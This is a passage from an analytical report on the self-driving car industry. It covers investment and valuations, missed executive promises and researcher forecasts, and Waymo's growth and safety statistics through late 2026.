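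In early 2021, soon after its $30 billion valuation, Cruise took over Voyage, a startup that had tried to simplify self-driving by operating in retirement communities in Florida. Highly valued companies can pay for takeovers in shares, so a boom in valuations also encourages mergers. What remained of Voyage's work went to General Motors' driver-assistance teams when Cruise closed.

Deal totals include all three transactions as activity in the sector, although two were distress sales. In 2020, two of the best-known AV developers concluded they could not continue independently, but a forecaster who treated every acquisition as a sign of confidence would have considered it a good year for the sector.

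### Listed companies and their shareholders

The self-driving truck developers Aurora, TuSimple and Embark went public in 2021, when investors were paying high prices for companies with little or no revenue. Aurora and Embark did so by merging with shell companies that had raised money for that purpose, which was faster than an ordinary listing. Shares in all three lost at least 80% of their value in 2022, although no board had decided to close its company and all three still had the cash they had raised the year before. Most of the selling had as much to do with rising interest rates as with trucks.

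A low share price hurts a company most when its cash runs low and it has to raise more. In September 2022 Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sent staff a memo that listed cost cuts, spin-offs, going private and a sale to Apple or Microsoft as possibilities. Aurora raised about $820 million in July 2023 by selling new shares at a small fraction of their price two years earlier, which left existing shareholders with a much smaller part of the company. It began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Embark never raised the money it needed, and Applied Intuition, which makes software for testing automated vehicles, bought it in 2023 for $71 million. TuSimple replaced its chief executive in March 2022, lost its general counsel that September and withdrew from the Nasdaq in early 2024.

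These companies' share prices fell by similar amounts in 2022, but the companies had very different fates, so the size of the fall is a bad guide to which of them had workable technology.

Mobileye's case differs because it had a profitable product in driver assistance. Its owner, Intel, reportedly hoped in late 2021 to list it at more than $50 billion. By October 2022 Intel had cut the target by roughly two-thirds, to about $16 billion. Intel still went ahead with the listing, but sold only a small part of the company and kept control, and Mobileye carried on much as before. The new target was close to the $15.3 billion Intel had paid for Mobileye five years earlier, which suggests that optimism in 2021 had inflated the earlier target.

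Lidar makers fared worst. About half a dozen went public in 2020 and 2021 on forecasts of sales to driverless fleets, but they lost orders whenever an AV developer or a carmaker that had promised AVs delayed or closed its program. Quanergy went public in February 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that December. Velodyne, whose spinning sensors were on the roofs of most early test cars, merged with its smaller rival Ouster in early 2023. Luminar, once worth more than $10 billion, went bankrupt in December 2025, when AV funding was already recovering. A supplier can evidently fail during a recovery if the developers with money build their own sensors, as Waymo does.

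The record doesn't support the Claims Journal columnist's conclusion that radical technology belongs with patient venture capital firms and away from "trigger-happy stock traders". The two largest closures, Argo and Cruise, happened at companies whose shares had never traded publicly, and each came in a single announcement. Aurora's public shareholders treated it harshly, but it could still raise money because some investors were always willing to buy new shares if they were cheap enough. Argo and Cruise also looked for outside money, but nobody wants to buy into a subsidiary that its own parent is trying to leave.

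Pony.ai and WeRide, China's best-known robotaxi developers, have also chosen to raise money from public shareholders instead of relying on a parent company. Both listed in New York in late 2024 and in Hong Kong in November 2025. No single company can shut either of them down as Ford shut down Argo, but both still lose money and will need to sell more shares to expand.

### Waymo and its parent

Analysts valued Waymo at about $30 billion in early 2021 (Fortune, 2026), and investors had just valued Cruise at the same amount. By the end of 2024, Cruise was worth almost nothing, while Waymo had raised $5.6 billion in a round reported that October (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024). Harrison gives Waymo's valuation in that round as $45 billion, roughly General Motors' market value at the time. Fifteen months later, investors put $16 billion into Waymo at a valuation of $126 billion.

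Few of those investors were paying for current earnings. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of its Other Bets division, which had third-quarter revenue of $372 million, or about $1.5 billion a year at that rate. Even if all of that revenue had come from robotaxis, investors would have valued Waymo at about 85 times its annual revenue.

Other Bets' losses are growing faster than its revenue. Hong reports that revenue rose 8% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion. Costs, the sum of revenue and loss, therefore rose from about $1.77 billion to $2.42 billion, and the share covered by revenue fell from about 19% to about 15%. This doesn't prove that the taxis lose money on each ride, because a company opening in new cities spends ahead of its income, and some of the growth in costs may come from the division's other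 ventures. But it fits what Farley said when he closed Argo. Four years later, driverless taxis operate in 15 American cities, but the division that runs the largest service is still far from a profit.

Other Bets lost more in that quarter than Cruise lost in all of 2024 before one-off charges, but the burden on its parent is lighter. Cruise's loss took about a tenth of what General Motors would otherwise have earned that year, while Other Bets takes about a twentieth of Alphabet's operating profit. Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value the day after it published those results, nearly four times investors' valuation of Waymo. Analysts blamed the search business, but Hong notes that shareholders had also just punished Alphabet for its spending. General Motors' executives vouched for Cruise until the week they stopped funding it, so public assurances from Alphabet would be weak evidence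 about Waymo's future.

Waymo has begun to seek money outside Alphabet. Prominent outside investors led the February round, although Bloomberg reported that Alphabet supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion. If all of the third-quarter loss were Waymo's, the round would cover about two years of losses at that rate. In October 2026 Waymo added the $5 billion loan. Its bankers had first asked lenders for $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Octus, whose source said that even this would be among the largest loans ever made to a company with negative operating earnings. Strong demand allowed Waymo to borrow more. *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (Dina, 2026) lists PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street as the lead lenders and repeats a Bloomberg report that the loan was priced at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate.

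The loan's margin alone costs Waymo about $260 million a year, before adding the benchmark rate. That is more than a sixth of Other Bets' current revenue. Alphabet could borrow for far less, so the lenders evidently treated Waymo as a risky company in its own right. Alphabet can decide to wait another year for a profit, but if Waymo misses a payment, its lenders can usually demand the whole loan back at once, which could bring the company down. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that some of the money will go towards raising the fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo is therefore borrowing at a high rate to expand a service that doesn't yet cover its costs, expecting that a larger fleet will.

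Valuations have kept rising, but on the basis of small transactions. In July 2026 Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, let employees sell $85 million of their shares, or 1% of the company, at a valuation of $8.5 billion (Prior, 2026, *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation*). Wayve's backers include Uber, which paid Aurora to take over its self-driving unit six years earlier.

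Waymo is now discussing a similar sale. Blackstone and Sequoia are in talks to lead a purchase of about $500 million of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, CFi.CN's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026) reported on 4 December. Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026) adds that the sale has not formally begun and that the terms may change. If it goes through, the purchase of less than 0.4% of the company will raise its valuation by $14 billion. The $500 million would go to the employees, so the sale would give Waymo no new money for cars.

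## Dated promises, surveys and bets compared with what happened

Investors who valued Waymo at $126 billion were relying on forecasts of what its cars will do and when. Companies, researchers, sceptics and people placing bets have made dated forecasts about self-driving cars since 2015, and many of the dates have passed. Executives missed almost all of theirs. Researchers who answered surveys gave later dates, and too few of those have passed to judge their accuracy.

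### What companies promised

Elon Musk of Tesla has made more of these promises than anyone else. Brooks's May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed* quotes several that the journalist Victor Luckerson collected for The Ringer. The table lists them with later promises from Tesla and others from Ford, General Motors and Cruise.

| Who, and when | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Missed |
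| Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford gave up on Argo AI in October 2022 without starting one |
| Tesla, 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their cars in about two years | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise dropped the date in July 2019 and won approval for a paid service in June 2022 |
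| Tesla, April 2019 | A million cars the next year that "no one needs to pay attention" to | Missed |
| Cruise, October 2022 | $1 billion of revenue in 2025 | General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Musk cut the target to about 60 in November |

Ford and General Motors promised driverless taxis in selected areas, which are much easier to achieve than a private car that drives itself anywhere. General Motors was about two and a half years late with a small version of what it had described. Musk's first deadline passed nine years ago, and nobody yet sells a fully automated car.

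Many people took Musk's 2019 promise to mean a million robotaxis in 2020. Brooks publicly predicted that there would be none on 31 December 2020. To count, a robotaxi had to run without a safety driver, on ordinary streets with human drivers, and take a paying member of the public to a destination they chose. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies and an enthusiast for the technology, offered to eat the million robotaxis if they appeared. Tesla began a taxi service in 2025, in Austin, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Musk wanted the service running in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of that year, but Brooks reported on 1 January 2026 that it was in none of them.

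Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that senior executives in the industry had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as met, either on time or since. Brooks compiled the list to show how strong the hype was, so it may leave out more careful executives, and he scores strictly. But even lenient scoring would be unlikely to produce a good record.

Aurora's founder, Chris Urmson, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. By 2019 he was talking about a gradual change "over the next 30 to 50 years". A reader of Brooks's post pointed to other forecasts Urmson made at about that time. In March 2019 he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years, which was far too many. Waymo's fleet, the largest in the United States, had only about 4,000 cars in autumn 2026. In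 April 2019 he expected small-scale services within five years, which proved right.

Companies made several of these promises while they were looking for money. Musk made his 2019 promise at an event for investors, and less than two weeks later Tesla began selling more than $2 billion of new shares and convertible bonds. General Motors had not withdrawn its 2019 date when SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed in May 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. SoftBank never paid $1.35 billion of that, which was due only once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. Cruise, which relied on General Motors for cash, gave its revenue target on a General Motors call.

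Fundraising explains Ford's promise less well, because Ford paid for its self-driving work from its own budget and needed no outside investor to believe its 2021 date. Yet it missed by as much as the others. The desire to raise money probably made executives bolder in public, but some seem to have believed their dates, since Ford went on to spend about $3 billion on Argo AI.

### What researchers expected

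Machine-learning researchers have answered questions about driving in at least five surveys since 2016. The wording changed so much between surveys that the answers don't form a trend.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. It asked when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, none of which involved driving. Driving came up only through "truck driver", one of four occupations on the questionnaire. An occupation counted as automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not any company used them.

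Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For truck drivers, the average curve reached 50% in 2027. Researchers from different regions agreed closely on this, with a median of 10.2 years for those who took their first degree in Asia, 10.6 for North America and 13.2 for Europe. On the automation of all jobs, by contrast, the medians for Asia and North America were 64 years apart.

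The 2027 date has not passed yet. Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas do part of a truck driver's job, mostly on highways, but nobody has automated the whole occupation. If that is still true at the end of 2027, the forecast won't have failed, because the respondents gave a 50% chance that full automation would come later.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. To test how well respondents could forecast, they asked for the probability that Level 4 vehicles would be available by the end of 2019 and Level 5 vehicles by the end of 2021. Nobody had a Level 5 car in 2021, but the paper doesn't report what probabilities people gave. It reports only that 41 of 157 experts answered 0% or 100% to at least one of four test questions, two of which had nothing to do with cars. Gruetzemacher and colleagues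 treated any such certainty as a mistake, although an expert who answered 0% to the Level 5 question would have been right.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that most respondents completed in autumn 2019. It asked researchers to forecast when an autonomous vehicle would drive more safely and efficiently than the median human "across a wide range of driving conditions". Someone had to achieve this and make it public, which is a harder test than feasibility. Eighteen researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach a set level, and their median answers were 5 years for 10%, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. Another 23 estimated the chance within a set number of years, and their median answers were 1% within one year, 20% within five and 70% within ten.

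Individual answers varied widely. Asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, one person in the first group said zero, meaning it had probably happened already, and another said 50. Because the groups were so small, the medians could easily have been several years earlier or later.

Researchers' answers also depend on how a question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, run in autumn 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Respondents given years and asked for probabilities put machines that outperform humans at every task 34 years away, while those given probabilities and asked for years put them 17 years away. On driving, however, the 2019 group given years was the more optimistic one.

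No vehicle had reached the milestone by late 2020, the one-year date in the 2019 survey. At the five-year date, in late 2024, Waymo offered rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, none of which gets regular snow, so it hadn't shown that it could handle a wide range of conditions. The median respondent had given the milestone only a 20% chance of being reached by then. The ten-year date falls in late 2029. Zhang and colleagues chose their new milestones partly because they would be easy to judge, but people will probably argue about this one, since they can reasonably disagree about what counts as a wide range of conditions.

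Later surveys went back to trucks. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies AI forecasts, asked how many years would pass before truck driving was "fully automatable", and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. According to AI Impacts, nearly all the questions matched those of the 2016 survey, while Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of theirs. Grace and colleagues also included truck driving in their 2023 survey. Researchers have therefore forecast automated trucks repeatedly, but they have made almost no forecasts about the city taxis that investors were funding.

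### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. For most events, he predicted "no earlier than" a certain year. For a few, he also gave a year by which he expects the event, and for some he predicted only that it won't happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions about cars, robotics, AI and space travel had held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic". His predictions gave earliest dates, so "no earlier than 2027" is still correct if the event happens in 2040. He was too optimistic in the sense that progress was even slower than those dates suggested. For example, many people called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, but their share was under 8.5%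 for the first three quarters of 2025.

Predictions that a technology will arrive "no earlier than" a given date favour a sceptic, because only an early arrival can prove them wrong. Brooks still chose dates close enough that his predictions could fail. The results of his four main predictions about driverless taxis depend on whether a service that uses remote assistance counts as driverless.

| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's own scoring | If remote assistance is allowed |
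|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco's 2023 services didn't count, because staff helped the cars | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, slightly early |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Unlikely before 2050, because of the shared use | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
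| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Likely to hold | Likely to hold, since Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city that go from any point to any other, even within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but humans help | Wrong by about eight years |

Brooks is strict because the companies promised cars that needed no people. He cites Cruise's admission that staff intervened a few percent of the time, and assumes the same of Waymo unless it says otherwise. He also mentions the people who clean and charge the cars, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. A human taxi driver does all this work, so a service that needs many helpers saves less money than its investors expected. Brooks therefore calls the rate of human intervention the key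 measure in his newer predictions, which run to the end of 2035.

However, ruling out any car that gets remote help is too strict a definition of driverless. Under SAE International's standard, a car can receive remote assistance and still be Level 4, because the assistance is advice and the car still does its own driving. Brooks accepts that a remote helper isn't the same as a driver taking the wheel. The three conditions he set in 2019 for a truly autonomous taxi did not mention remote staff, and Waymo's present service meets all three.

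If remote assistance is allowed, Brooks was far too pessimistic about San Francisco and right or nearly right about the other three. He still did much better than the executives on his list.

### Paul Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds in early 2016 that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in 10 American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, between 50% and 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% in 2018.

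Christiano lost his bet. In July 2023, only Waymo's Phoenix service clearly met his standard. Someone pointed out that Cruise was running or starting up in about eight cities, but it used waiting lists, and some San Francisco customers could ride only at night in half the city. Waymo passed 10 cities some time between February and October 2026, about three years late.

In July 2023, Christiano thought 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable estimate given the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the timing depended on several things that could have turned out differently, including the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing.

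Christiano then gave a new median forecast of 2.5 years, or January 2026, for when the public could hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. He expected it to take about a year longer if the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. He had raised both figures within a minute of posting them, and told readers that this showed how loosely he held them.

At the start of January 2026 Waymo operated in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, all among the 50 largest cities. Zoox was also giving free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied, so at most six cities counted on the date Christiano had given. Waymo planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando during 2026, all large enough except Orlando. If its 15 cities in October included those five, the total was at least nine, and any large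 city among the remaining five would have made ten. The milestone therefore probably arrived between one and nine months after Christiano's median. That is a good result for a forecast made two and a half years ahead, especially since a median leaves half the probability for later dates. His stricter version, due in January 2027, is less likely to come true on time because driverless services usually start in part of a city.

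### What one lost bet can show

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Christiano's 60% scored 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the ten-city forecast didn't come true in time. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and one of 10% would have scored 0.01.

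| Forecast | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens | Average score if the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If the true chance in 2016 was 30%, as Christiano later came to think, then 30% was the best forecast and would have had the best average score over many reruns of history. But there was only one outcome, and the person who said 10% got the best score of the three despite being too pessimistic. A forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0.

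A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, which nobody can check with one event. Christiano's loss is only weak evidence that 60% was too high, because a failure is 1.75 times as likely if the true chance of success is 30% as it is if the chance is 60% (0.7 divided by 0.4). Ten independent failures in a row would be about 270 times as likely at 30% as at 60%. His dozen bets don't help, because they all depended on much the same event.

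The 18 missed promises on Brooks's list have a similar weakness. They all depended on how fast one technology improved, so they count as more than one independent observation but fewer than 18. Even so, executives who announce a product date usually mean that it is very likely, and a 90% forecast that fails gets a Brier score of 0.81.

Researchers' surveys cover many different events, so they allow a better test. Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 answers that about 3.9 milestones should have happened by January 2022, and two had. For their own 2019 survey, the expected number was about 1.7, and one had. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Researchers may have been slightly too optimistic about AI in those years, but the counts don't suggest they were wildly so. The 2019 group's median forecast for driving, 20% within five years, scores 0.04 if the milestone is judged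 not to have been met by late 2024.

### Whether the experts were too optimistic

Christiano drew on his lost bets when estimating how soon general AI might arrive. He rejects the common story that everyone was wildly optimistic about self-driving cars. Most of the experts and technology workers he spoke to in 2016 thought even odds for 2023 were too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars called his view crazy. He thinks people infer optimism from vague headlines, from "Elon Musk saying things", and from company valuations, which a modest chance of success could justify.

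The survey forecasts were more cautious than some of the promises. Ford promised driverless taxis for 2021 less than two months after Grace and colleagues finished a survey whose respondents, on average, gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated by 2027. Trucks and taxis are different problems, but a six-year gap is wide. Respondents to the 2019 survey gave only a 20% chance that a car would drive better than a human within five years, while Musk was promising such a car for the following year.

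His own conversations are weaker evidence. He offered even odds, so only people who thought the chance was below half had reason to bet against him. The bets also show very little about how sceptical those people were, because someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 5% would both have accepted. Brooks remembers the period differently, and says his 2018 predictions seemed very pessimistic compared with the mood of the time.

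Like Musk, Ford's chief executive and General Motors' leadership gave dates or numbers that proved much too hopeful. So did Aurora's founder, Chris Urmson, even though he knew the engineering as well as anyone. Christiano is probably right that many researchers and engineers doubted the dates in private, but they did not set the budgets. Ford's management controlled the money and chose 2021 as its target, and nobody published the probability that Ford's engineers would have given that date.

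## What the vehicles could do, year by year

No company offered the public driverless rides when Ford and General Motors set their target dates. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. It is still the only American company with several years of public data on driverless operation, so any record of technical progress that leaves out investment is mostly a record of Waymo.

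### Miles, rides and cars

| When | Driverless miles so far | Paid rides a week | US metro areas | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Early 2023 | 1 million (February) | 10,000 (May) | – | – |
| December 2023 | 7.1 million | – | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | 22.2 million | – | – | About 600 in San Francisco and Phoenix |
| 2025 | 127 million (September) | 250,000 (April) | 5 (November) | – |
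| December 2025 | 170.7 million | – | 5 | – |
| Early 2026 | 220.6 million (March) | More than 400,000 (February) | 6 | – |
| June 2026 | More than 270 million | – | – | – |
| October 2026 | More than 300 million | – | 15 | About 4,000 |

Waymo (2023) announced the first million miles, and The Verge reported the totals for December 2023 and June 2024. Later totals also come from Waymo, through CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) and the company's own safety pages. All of them count miles with no human driver on board, with or without passengers. The California State Assembly's briefing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives 61.5 million miles for Waymo in California from 2023 to September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.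 Nearly half the miles earned no fares, because cars also have to reach the next customer, charge and return to a depot.

The cumulative total grew about 270-fold between February 2023 and June 2026, but the miles added each quarter have recently been nearly flat. Waymo added about 44 million miles in the last quarter of 2025 and about 50 million in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Part of the first-quarter increase came from older miles, because *From the road* (2026), Waymo's June safety update, counted Atlanta for the first time. The totals cover only the five longest-running areas, so they leave out miles driven in the new areas where Waymo has been sending cars. Waymo also paused freeway rides in May.

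Ride counts have misled people in a similar way. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had grown 25-fold in two years, to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that they could reach a million by early 2026. Waymo reported 400,000 in February 2026. The company's target is also a million a week, and one estimate suggests that it has nearly got there. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) scaled up 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area by fleet size to about 4 million nationally, or roughly 920,000 a week.

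A million rides a week is probably too high an estimate for the middle of 2026. Each of the Bay Area's 1,200 or so cars would have to complete about 38 rides a day, one every 38 minutes around the clock, and the cars in every newer city would have to be just as busy. In early 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week and giving 400,000 rides, or about 10 miles per ride, including empty miles. At that rate, a million rides would take about 10 million miles a week, but the five older areas, which have about four-fifths of the cars, averaged less than 4 million in the spring. Half a million rides a week is a better guess.

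Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 8,000 by the end of December and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026). To reach 8,000 on time, the company would have to add as many cars in ten weeks as it had put into service in its whole history.

### Thirteen areas or fifteen

News reports from autumn 2026 give different counts of the places Waymo serves. Herger put the number at 13 on the day Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened, but the Bloomberg list in the same article has 14 entries. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) also gave 14. Las Vegas opened on 14 September (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*), bringing the total to 15. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026)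 still gave 13 in November, probably from an old count.

The correct count is 15 metro areas: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando, Houston, San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. San José is not counted separately because it is part of the Bay Area service. Ten of the 50 largest US cities had a service before Denver and San Diego opened, so Waymo had reached Christiano's milestone of driverless rides in 10 of those cities by the end of August, if services that still took riders from a waiting list count.

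The number of cities served is a poor measure of size. Bloomberg's list has more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Several of the newer services cover 50 or 60 square miles, compared with 350 in Phoenix. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion of existing areas that added more ground than four or five new cities of that size would.

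### What a disengagement report counts

Before there were services to measure, journalists and investors ranked AV companies by their disengagements. Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses AVs in the state, required companies that tested there to report each one. The Assembly paper defines a disengagement as an occasion when the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over at once. For a car with no driver, it meant any occasion when safety required someone to deactivate the system.

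Disengagement rates varied widely between companies. For 2019, The Verge reported 0.49 disengagements per 1,000 miles at Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, and 10.6 at another company. Nuro's software wasn't necessarily 20 times better, because test drivers have to judge whether safety requires them to step in, and cautious companies tell them to do so early. Companies also choose where to test, and wide suburban roads are much easier than central San Francisco. Nuro's rate came from 34 disengagements in 68,762 miles, so a few months on harder streets could have changed it substantially. Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone* notes that the reports were never meant for comparing companies.

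The mileage in the same reports is also a poor guide to progress.

| Reporting year (December to November) | Test miles in California | Of which driverless |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | About 0.5 million | – |
| 2017–18 | More than 2 million | – |
| 2021–22 | 5.7 million | 0.6 million |
| 2022–23 | 9.1 million | 3.3 million |
| 2023–24 | 4.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 2024–25 | More than 9 million | 4.2 million |

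The early figures are from CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019), and those for 2022–23 and 2023–24 are from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) and *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The drop in 2024 doesn't mean the technology got worse. Companies reported only the miles they drove under a testing permit, which left out the rides they sold once their cars were good enough. Cruise had lost its permits in October 2023, and Waymo's taxis ran under a separate deployment permit, so Waymo's miles with paying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles were not counted.

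California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report system failures, vehicle immobilisations and total miles under both testing and deployment permits, and hard braking during testing. The new measures are closer to what other road users experience and will cover commercial fleets, but they are not comparable with the figures from before 2026.

### Why a demonstration came so long before a service

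Thirteen years passed between DARPA's urban contest and the start of Waymo's public service, and more than fifteen between the contest and Waymo's millionth driverless mile. The main reason is that the failures that matter are very rare. American drivers cause about one death per 92 million miles. A machine ten times as deadly would go about 9 million miles between deaths. It would have a 93% chance of driving 700,000 miles, the distance Google's cars had covered by 2014, without killing anyone. Investors in 2014 could not have told a dangerous system from a safe one on the evidence available to them.

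Rare failures are also hard to anticipate. In October 2021 a driverless test car belonging to Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the state withdrew the company's permit. According to the Assembly paper, the federal regulator NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding differences between numbers, which the software could mistake for an error in the car's location. The software shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a fault. Correcting the software afterward doesn't undo a crash, whereas a programmer can fix a rounding error in a spreadsheet and run it again.

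A company then has to check much of its work again in each new place. Waymo began carrying riders chosen from a sign-up list in Dallas in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. In a blog post that month, it said it would soon test driverless cars on the city's freeways, the final step before offering those routes to passengers. Regulators also add delays. The DMV approved a larger area of California for Waymo on 21 November 2025, but the company also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers there. The commission gave it almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026), and Waymo opened service in San Diego about two weeks after that.

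### How many miles would prove safety

In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated how far AVs would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. It used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, it has to cover a distance that a fleet with the human death rate would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

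e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to reach RAND's figure. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. No company could drive that far in testing, so companies have to start selling rides before they have the proof. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that allow this. They require 50,000 miles of testing in cars at each stage, about a five-thousandth of RAND's figure, along with a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

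Waymo passed 275 million miles in about July 2026, but its driverless cars may have been involved in fatal crashes. The Assembly paper counts two deaths in crashes that AV companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. If Waymo's driverless cars were involved in both, the company has covered only about half the distance it needs to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 300 million miles, and the difference between two and three is too small to show which is safer. The comparison also favors Waymo, because the human average includes rural roads and motorways, where crashes are deadlier than on city streets.

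The formula makes two further assumptions that don't hold for driverless fleets. It assumes the system doesn't change, but Waymo keeps updating its software, and strictly speaking the count should restart from zero with each new version. It also assumes failures are independent. If one human driver misreads a junction, the next may well get it right, but thousands of cars running the same software can all misread it on the same day.

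Pessimists have also used this kind of arithmetic to forecast long delays. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, assumed that the death rate falls as test miles accumulate, following the formula α × t^(−β) × s. Here t is miles driven, β is the rate of improvement, α is the starting failure rate and s is deaths per fatal crash. In the paper's worked example, matching human drivers takes about 4 trillion miles if β is 0.5, and about 250 million times as many if β is 0.3. Perrone, who runs an AV company, offered these values only as an illustration. But with β at 0.5, they imply more than 600 deaths in the first 270 million miles, whereas the whole industry has reported two. Waymo's cars either started much safer than the example assumed or improved much faster.

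### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers, so researchers compare crashes that cause injuries. Waymo's researchers count the crashes its cars have had while driving with no human driver, whoever was at fault. They then estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using the average human crash rate on ordinary streets in the same areas. Quartz (2026) described this as a comparison with humans driving identical routes, which would be a stricter test.

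The largest peer-reviewed study covers 56 million miles. According to eWeek, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. Waymo has since repeated the comparison using longer driving records.

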